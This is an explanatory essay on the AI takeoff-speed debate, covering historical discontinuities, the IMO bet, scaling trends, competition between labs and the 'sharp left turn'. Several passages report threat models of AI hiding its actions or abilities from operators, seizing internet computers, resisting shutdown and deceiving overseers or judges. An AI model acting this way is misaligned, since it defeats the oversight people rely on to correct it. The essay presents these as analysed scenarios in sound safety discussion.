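This is good evidence that such designs exist, but it does not show that AI developers will reach one before they have built weaker general systems that are already useful. Yudkowsky granted that current training methods follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

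A second argument comes from thresholds such as the critical point of Fermi's reactor, where each neutron produces one new neutron on average. Below that point, if each neutron produces m new ones on average, a single neutron starts a chain of 1/(1 − m) neutrons on average, which is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. Yudkowsky remarks that a nearly critical reactor preceded the first critical one in Chicago by only an hour.

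He sees similar thresholds in the situations where an AI might act. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, because they would catch it. That reason disappears once the AI can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour.

Some thresholds can be predicted, however. The neutron count rises in a regular way as m approaches 1, and Fermi's team used such measurements to predict when its reactor would become critical. The equivalent quantity for self-improving AI is the return to research, r. Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so nobody can yet use it to give a similar warning.

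Yudkowsky also argues that one missing insight may make everything else work. A forerunner with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas, he says, may have far less than 95% of the effect. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' early prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario that he and others commonly discussed a decade or two ago, a "brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

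Christiano accepts that inventions can be sudden but thinks they usually start small. The Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aircraft were becoming an industry, with many people making steady improvements. The transformer fits this pattern fairly well, because its full value appeared only as companies scaled it up.

### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned partly from records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design and started with only the rules. It learned by playing against itself, and after three days it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil.

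Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson in an essay that month, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Hanson had argued that ability comes mostly from accumulated content, and that a single laboratory would not get far ahead because it depends on tools and knowledge from others. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge about Go that humans had built up over centuries, and it played better without it. Yudkowsky added that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years without improving their own design. He concluded that AI did not even need self-improvement to produce something that looked like FOOM.

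Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task. A simple design may be enough to master it, he argued, but a system able to do most human work may need many different parts, so the result is weak evidence of how complicated general intelligence is. Language models have since partly supported both men. One fairly simple design handles a wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated content Hanson stressed.

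Christiano later estimated the size of the jump in years, in a published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. DeepMind rated its best system of 2017 about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so progress was 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for more powerful hardware during play and something more because self-play exaggerates rating differences. After some hesitation he settled on about ten years, which is AI Impacts' boundary for a moderate discontinuity.

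He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in computer Go. Chess programmers had been competing for decades, and AI Impacts found that the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. If jumps happen mainly in neglected fields, they should be less likely in AI now that companies invest heavily in it. Two board games are weak evidence for this pattern, but it is also what one would expect when many people are searching for the same improvements.

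### A slightly worse version first

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued from two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, because before any AI is excellent at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it. He therefore expected the world to be changing dramatically for some years before superintelligence arrived.

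Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, applied a general form of the test to estimates of past output. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff in this sense would therefore be rare but not unprecedented.

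Yudkowsky rejects the second premise. He expects economic output to keep growing at an ordinary rate until an AI kills everybody. He argues that regulation keeps imperfect technology out of the economy. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up delivery. An AI might also conceal its abilities while it was too weak to act on them.

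Kokotajlo objects to using economic output at all. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, and this could come years before growth speeds up. By 1700 European empires ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. The analogy is loose, since the empires took centuries to gain power, but it shows that power can shift a lot before growth speeds up.

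Output statistics also depend on prices, which can make two very different levels of technology look almost the same. If AI makes half of a typical basket of goods ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the rest, the basket costs 55% of what it did. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50%.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that the test can classify even perfectly smooth progress as a fast takeoff. The main reply, evidently by Christiano, offers a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, and human output grew as well, so total output had already doubled and the takeoff counts as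 slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold every year and human output 3%, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about 12% as much as people do. In the four years before that, total output rises by only about a quarter. The takeoff counts as fast even though AI output never departs from its trend. The test therefore measures how steeply AI's contribution grows, not whether it jumps.

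In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that was for outcomes close to the boundary. He gave a sudden leap from a nearly unchanged world less than a 10% chance, and that estimate was still falling. He also gave reasons to expect a slower takeoff than in the model, such as the time needed to build computers and the extra value people and AI produce by working together.

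### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors. The researchers collected suggestions of abrupt advances, found historical data and decided whether a straight line or an exponential curve best described earlier progress. They then measured how far ahead of that trend each new record was. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it remarkable.

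They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, in 20 of the trends, and 39 of these were jumps of a century or more. Only 14 of the 88 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
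| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
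| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Several of these jumps resulted from steady progress that crossed a threshold, as Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The Wright Flyer of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aircraft needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing, and by the time they had it, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had tracked both range and speed could have predicted the jump.

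How far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of the trend in ship size depends on the curve fitted to earlier ships. It was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially. Their sizes actually followed something closer to a curve that accelerates towards infinity, which puts the ship only 11 or 13 years ahead. A jump in a measurement is also not necessarily a jump in importance. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship could still deliver a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

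AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and 32% of them had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That figure is therefore something like an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It guesses that about four would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, and says even that may be too high.

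These figures count jumps at any point in a technology's history, whereas a jump to superintelligence would have to come near human level. By these figures, such a jump is unlikely unless there is a specific reason to expect it. There were several reasons to expect one from nuclear weapons, including a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction with a threshold and a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The survey has little evidence on AI itself. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom, did not produce a ten-year jump in accuracy, but the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

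### The 2021 debate and the Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in September 2021 about what kind of technology AI was. Christiano compared it to semiconductors, aircraft and solar panels, which improved gradually as industries grew up around them. He thought Yudkowsky was predicting something even more abrupt than the atomic bomb, the most extreme case Christiano found plausible, and asked for any other technology with a similarly discontinuous effect. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright Flyer and said that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. He added that he was worried about AI because he expected it to differ from earlier technologies.

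Christiano then wanted a prediction they could test before the end of the world, and in November he and Yudkowsky found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which each country's best school pupils try to solve six hard problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano invited him to give a higher number and, when he didn't, treated his forecast as 16%.

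Yudkowsky and Christiano took most of the conditions for their bet, including the time limits, from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for testing AI on the International Math Olympiad. The Grand Challenge also required developers to release the program publicly before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky excluded this condition and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano later clarified, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he wanted the bet to depend on an AI built before the contest. They bet no money, and Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if he won.

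In July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the conditions quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. A reader of the bet at first doubted that the announcement met the agreed standard. According to a later comment, the market resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

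The result should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view against Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability (16% against 8%). Someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should move to 67% for Yudkowsky, and someone who had given him a 20% chance should move to 33%. If no AI had won, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Even a factor of two may be too much, because neither man had studied the question for long and the bet tested a few hours of guesswork as much as their theories of AI. One reader had posted an estimate of 30%, which by the same measure did nearly twice as well as Yudkowsky's.

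Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine and there was hardly any trend to extend. That second judgment has held up better. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medal was an incremental step, mainly in reliability. The models solved problems that were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, a level at which earlier systems already worked, and failed on the one very hard problem. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving a contest's hardest problem at only 4%, and he was apparently right.

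The gold medal therefore came sooner than Christiano expected, but it is weak evidence about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps. The two men had looked for a forecast closer to their main dispute but found none that would resolve in time.

### Smooth error and abrupt abilities

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by about 0.89, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. This looks like strong evidence for Christiano's view, although useful abilities might still arrive suddenly while the error falls smoothly.

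Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected apparent cases of sudden jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the GPT-3 family, for example, scores on simple arithmetic stayed close to zero as the models grew, then rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

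Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. Researchers often gave a model no credit unless its whole answer was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the sudden rises became gradual.

If a task has n steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^n.

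| Success on each step | Task of 10 steps | Task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a benchmark of 100-step tasks, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail almost every task, but at 99.9% it would complete most of them. If the error rate on each step halves every two months, the model improves from 95% to 99.9% in about eleven months. Its score can therefore rise from near zero to near the maximum within a year while the underlying skill improves at a constant rate. This happens most easily when the tasks are about equally difficult, so an index that combines many tests of different difficulty, such as the ECI, is better for detecting real jumps.

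The 2023 reply makes sudden jumps less mysterious, but a jump in usefulness can still be real, since a research project with a fatal mistake at step 60 may be worthless. Researchers who measure success on single steps may get early warning of a useful ability, while the pass rate on the whole task is still close to zero, provided they know which steps matter and how many the task requires. They usually don't know either of these things for a task that no AI has completed, such as running a research laboratory or overthrowing a government.

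All of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. He said in 2021 that some part of any process will look continuous, and that "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." He would expect a model's error to fall smoothly while its abilities appear abruptly. But almost any history of AI would fit his statement, so the fit is only weak evidence for his view.

Christiano's second premise, that somewhat worse systems have large effects, was a riskier claim. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it was true of systems that already existed. In 2021, Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". But flawed AI has turned out to be worth a lot of money, as Christiano expected. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning roughly $20 billion a year from models that still made frequent mistakes.

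However, Christiano's test requires AI to transform the world economy, which it has not yet done. In his reply about smooth takeoffs, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the answer would depend heavily on how one valued investments in AI. Revenue is still much closer to the lower range.

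Christiano's forecast of November 2026 leaves less time for a slow takeoff. He thought a superintelligence was about one-third likely to arrive within a year. If it did, and output doubled within the year after that, there would very probably have been no time for a four-year doubling first. The takeoff would then count as fast by his test, even if AI had improved smoothly throughout.

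## One winning project or many competitors

A takeoff could be fast by Christiano's test without producing a single winner, because several companies might go through it at the same time. A local takeoff requires one project to pull away from the rest, and a decisive strategic advantage also requires that project to be able to overcome everyone else's weapons, money and computers. A slow takeoff could still lead to both if, for example, a government's secret programme were ten years ahead of every rival.

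### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies have the same staff, chips and methods, but one is three months ahead. Its advantage is the ability a company gains in three months at the current pace. The leader is 19% more able than its rival if ability doubles every year, and eight times as able if it doubles every month.

Under the toy equation for self-improvement, dI/dt = I^k, both companies move along the same curve, so the lead stays at three months. The table shows how the gap in ability changes over time, giving the leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's, starting when the follower's is 1.

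| k | At the start | After 1 year | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 4 |

When k is above 1, the gap widens even though neither company does anything to the other. When k is below 1, it narrows.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In the earlier example of five companies, the slowest was never more than one model behind. As the time between models fell from twelve months to four, so did the slowest company's lag, and the gap in ability stayed the same. Whether a takeoff becomes local therefore depends largely on whether rivals can copy the leader's advances as fast as the leader makes them.

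### Why one project might win

In the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, rivals can't copy the winning team because they don't know what it has found, or even that it exists. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Yudkowsky has claimed that human-level AI needs ridiculously little compute. If he is right, such a team could work without investors, customers or a noticeable data centre.

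Yudkowsky gave other reasons in his 2008 exchange with Hanson (in Hanson and Yudkowsky). Many people can use the same good design, but they can't all control the same computers. An AI that took over the poorly defended machines on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had with his fellow scientists, especially if each hoped to be the first to win an enormous prize.

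In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the leading project's lead over the next one, an argument that doesn't require the leading team to be small. In past technology races, the runner-up usually followed within months or a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably end before a second project began its own, while one lasting decades would give many projects time to catch up. If the takeoff lasted months or years, either outcome would be possible.

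The lag also depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets. Published papers, spies and staff who change jobs all shorten it. But Bostrom pointed out that openness can also help a small project win. If most of the earlier work is public, one person or a small group might add the last idea and overtake everybody. He thought this more likely if AI needed only a few basic principles than if engineers had to tune many parts and load a lot of content by hand. Language models rest on a few fairly simple principles, but training them costs far more than most small groups can afford.

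### Why the lead might not last

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a scenario he doubts, in which a small team starts with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" and grows until it dominates.

World output is over $100 trillion a year, so a team spending $10 million accounts for about one ten-millionth of it. To match the rest of the world within three months, the team would have to double its resources about 23 times, or once every four days. No company has ever come close to doing this. But a project that could steal computers or invent a new weapon would not have to outproduce the world to overpower it.

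In 2008 Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and smaller when information leaks, when competitors use shared standards, and when they buy from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

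Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added some of his own, but he and Hanson disagreed about which would matter most. So far, AI companies have looked more like Hanson's leaky industries. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and nearly every leading language model now uses some version of it. The companies that make these models also buy many of their chips from the same suppliers.

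Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, questioned whether a single AI would dominate. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which developers build many systems for limited tasks, including the tasks that make up AI research. Together these services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, and speed up AI progress, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

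Today's industry partly fits this description. People mostly give AI limited tasks, and AI speeds up research by helping with many separate steps. But a few general models do much of the work that Drexler imagined specialised ones doing, and companies are training these models to work alone for longer. His description also leaves open who owns the services. A company whose services improved one another faster than its rivals' did could still pull ahead, even if none of the services was an independent agent.

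### How close the leading companies are

The lead in public test scores has changed often. Epoch AI has tracked which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none kept it for 100 days.

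These figures exaggerate the competition between companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but Epoch counted models, and one OpenAI model often replaced another. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and its o1 followed in December, which kept the company in front for 194 days. Its o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro held the lead from 10 June 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November.

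The margins are better evidence of close competition. The best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about four points every three months. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 161.0. The difference is about a week of progress at that pace, and far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. ProPakistani reported at the time that Fable 5 was a point ahead, but Epoch's later estimates reversed the order. Google's best public score was 155.1, nearly five months behind at the same pace.

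Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also trail the best closed models, but by months. The best in Epoch AI's data, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass that score, seven months earlier. By the same measure, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, was five months behind. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks and cites some evidence of this among open-weight models.

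Followers can also catch up with much less compute. In April 2026, V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored almost the same as GPT-5 had eight months before. It used about a seventh of the training compute, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Followers still need a lot of hardware. Epoch estimates that training V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard choice for AI companies in 2023, would need about 30 years to do that, at about 10^15 operations a second each. The largest data centres that AI companies use draw hundreds of megawatts, so electricity suppliers would almost certainly notice them.

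This is strong evidence that language models did not develop as the basement scenario describes, but much weaker evidence that no large company will pull far ahead of the others. In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level in public, but they might not stay level if progress sped up.

### Hidden leads, theft and automated research

Public rankings compare only released models, so they leave out any that companies are still using privately. If a company holds each model back for three months, its hidden lead is four points at the recent pace and eight at twice that pace. Eight points is more than the gap between Google and the leaders in June. METR examined three unreleased models at Anthropic, so such models do exist. But rivals have them too, so outsiders can't tell whether the real gap between companies is larger or smaller than the public one.

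Theft could very quickly close the gap between a leading project and its competitors. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that security at the leading AI companies is not strong enough. If one of them built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the model, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. A thief with a copy of the model would be barely behind in software, but might have far fewer chips and therefore progress more slowly.

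Theft of AI models would make a single winner less likely, but Christiano thinks it would also make the situation more dangerous. A company with a secure lead could use some of that lead to slow down and run tests. If China had stolen the same system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the company would find it very hard to slow down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. Christiano therefore wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

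Automated research could widen the lead instead. The company with the best AI would also have the best automated researchers, and if their work made progress accelerate, the gap would grow as it does in the table for k = 1.5. Hanson's leaks might also slow, because AI systems working inside one company don't publish their discoveries or take them to another employer, as some human researchers do. Somebody could still steal their results. A shortage of chips for experiments would limit the advantage, but less for a company that has more chips than its rivals.

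There is little evidence yet on whether this is happening. METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled concerns only one company, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling further ahead of its competitors. If they have sped up by the same amount and are still the same number of months behind, the gap in ability has doubled too. If they now copy Anthropic's advances faster than before, the gap may not have grown at all.

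### Could a small project still win with a different kind of AI?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes defends much of the old picture but applies it to a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. He doesn't expect language models ever to become superintelligent, however much companies add to their training. He thinks nearly all their power comes from imitating human text, which quickly gives them much of what people already know but makes it hard for them to go far beyond it.

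He expects researchers to replace them with an AI that learns as the brain does. He describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million repeating units. The brain's whole design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet the brain can do work that evolution never selected for, a point Yudkowsky had also made. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have not yet found.

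Byrnes thinks such an AI could learn to perform at human level with less than a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, which the ten H100 chips could finish in just over three weeks. He also guesses that researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years to turn a system that seems irrelevant into a superintelligence, and that this would take at most about two years. *AI 2027* assumed millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes therefore expects a sharp, local takeoff even if AI does none of the research, whereas Yudkowsky put much more weight on self-improvement.

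Byrnes also predicts that, once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train such an AI. He still expects one system to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He points to unexploited opportunities, such as badly secured chips, profitable businesses that nobody has started and people who are easy to manipulate. A superintelligence could use these to gain power, and each gain would help it make the next. He argues that spreading weaker AI around the world beforehand wouldn't prevent this, because a much stronger system could outbid or defeat all of it.

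The longest reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, apparently by Ryan Greenblatt, applies Christiano's argument that slightly worse versions come first. Greenblatt thinks somebody would first build an inefficient brain-like AI, run it on a very large cluster of computers and perhaps combine it with language models. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He adds that simple ideas can take a long time to develop, since today's language models took many years of research even though a 30-page guide could explain their core. He also estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman performance might take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

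Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. Researchers might then find a few of them and spend years with an AI that was general but weak or very expensive. Someone replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Byrnes similarly thinks that brain-like AI won't do anything language models can't already do while an essential part is missing, so it will impress nobody until the work is nearly finished.

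He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that this comparison supports a different forecast, in which language models first automate a substantial share of human work and a new method then overtakes the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. Google also provided the money and computers behind AlphaGo.

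A small group is also less likely to win if the discovery happens the way Byrnes expects. He expects researchers to make progress by experimenting with toy models and publishing their results, which the large companies could read too. If the companies recognised the idea's importance, they could run it on thousands of times as many chips. The small group would win only if the companies ignored the work until it was too late, which is possible if the work looks useless for as long as Byrnes expects.

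The history of language models can't refute his view, because he is writing about a different technology, which he thinks will probably take 5 to 25 years to arrive. But it removes one of the original reasons for expecting a small project to win. The first AI systems to do a wide range of intellectual work came from large companies with expensive hardware, and competitors matched each advance within months. A leading company could still pull away, even without a secret insight, if its AI began to improve faster than competitors could copy it.

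## Evolution, the "sharp left turn" and a single chance to get alignment right

Whether one company builds the first dangerous AI or several reach that level together, Yudkowsky thinks developers will get only one chance to align it. In "AGI Ruin", he writes that he would settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does think the problem can be solved, and says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

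His example of what such a textbook might contain comes from the history of neural networks. For decades most of them used the sigmoid, a complicated function that transmits training signals badly through many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which replaces every negative number with zero, works far better. They had decades to find it because a poor network did little harm. Yudkowsky fears that the builders of the first dangerous AI will use methods as flawed as the sigmoid and die before they can replace them.

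### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky spreads the argument over more than a dozen points, which come down to six premises:

1. Some future AI will be able to kill everyone, or to stop people from ever correcting it. *(Needs only a point of no return.)*
2. Developers can learn from failures before that point, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. *(Needs only a point of no return.)*
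3. No safe test can fully show how an AI behaves when it really has the chance to take over. *(Needs only a point of no return.)*
4. Alignment methods that worked on weaker systems will probably fail on that one. *(Needs only a point of no return, though a sudden jump would make failure more likely.)*
5. Many faults will appear at almost the same time, too quickly for developers to repair them one by one. *(Needs a sudden jump, or progress that outruns repair.)*
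6. Developers can't escape by building only weak systems, because within two years of the first dangerous AI, five other groups will be able to build one. *(Needs neither, but does need competitors who keep going.)*

If all six are true, alignment has to work on the first dangerous system and probably won't.

Anyone who accepts that an AI could one day take over has little reason to dispute what Yudkowsky says about learning and testing. He and Soares restated that part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. They call the two periods Before and After. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, imagines someone considering making a colleague, Bob, dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople can still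 beat him up or take the job away, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* makes the same point with King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he abdicated. His abdication gave them new opportunities without making them any cleverer, so this version of the problem can arise without a jump in ability.

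Developers could try to provoke the later faults early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky replies that they would have to foresee every dangerous fault, reproduce it realistically and find a fix that still works on the stronger system. He also argues that many faults will appear late, including deliberate deception of the developers, which he expects of a superintelligence. If deception appears at a typical point in the order, about half of the other faults will appear only after an AI has started to deceive people. He makes clear that this estimate reflects ignorance about the order, and deception could just as well be among the first faults or the last.

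Faults could also pile up without a jump. In the earlier example of five companies, the time between models falls from twelve months to four. If developers need six months to understand and repair a fault, at first they finish well before the next model arrives, but by the end they are still working on the fault when the next model arrives.

### Why abilities might outrun alignment

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, proposed a mechanism for why earlier methods will fail. He expects some team to build an AI whose skills extend so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and more or less threatens the world single-handedly. He expects its alignment to prove shallow at the same moment. He calls this the sharp left turn.

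Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that the staff describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers questions about moral dilemmas as well as it answers anything else. The staff decide that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly. What it learned about accurate reasoning still works in new situations, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to resist and deceive its operators.

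On this view, the two kinds of training differ because the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not values. Suppose one AI wants to cure diseases and another wants high ratings from the people who judge its cures. Both need the same chemistry, and if either gets it wrong, its experiments fail and training can fix the error. But the second AI's wrong goal won't make any experiment fail. As long as curing patients is the best way to get high ratings, the two behave alike, and the difference shows only when the second finds an easier way, such as deceiving the judges.

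Soares describes good reasoning as a well into which many kinds of training push an AI. The AI's goals can vary independently of how well it reasons, and no similar well pulls them towards the goals its developers prefer. Better reasoning can also undo earlier training, because an AI that thinks clearly about almost any goal will notice that it can't achieve that goal if people switch it off.

None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Humans surpassed every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains, and Soares has that kind of general intelligence in mind. But he does expect a leap, and he says he is summarising his position on this point rather than arguing for it.

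A comment under the post questions whether good reasoning and stubborn pursuit of a goal must arrive together, even if they share an underlying structure. Before the Industrial Revolution, someone could have argued that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon be able to create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making even a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than people can generate. Similarly, an AI might become an excellent scientist long before it cares about avoiding shutdown, and developers could use it in the meantime.

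The theory is also hard to test. Soares does not count an AI's success on moral questions as evidence against him, because knowing what people value is different from caring about it. He admits that anyone sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could an AI that passed certain levels of ability without a left turn, but he could not specify those levels in advance.

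### The evidence from human evolution

Because there is so little evidence from AI itself, both men rely on evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Earlier in the debate, Yudkowsky used human evolution to estimate the returns on intelligence and the chance of a jump, but here the argument from evolution is about goals.

Natural selection favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations through its own children and its relatives'. Selection on this single criterion was very strict and lasted an immense time, yet people did not evolve the goal of spreading their genes. They evolved hunger, a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, which happened to produce descendants in their ancestors' environments.

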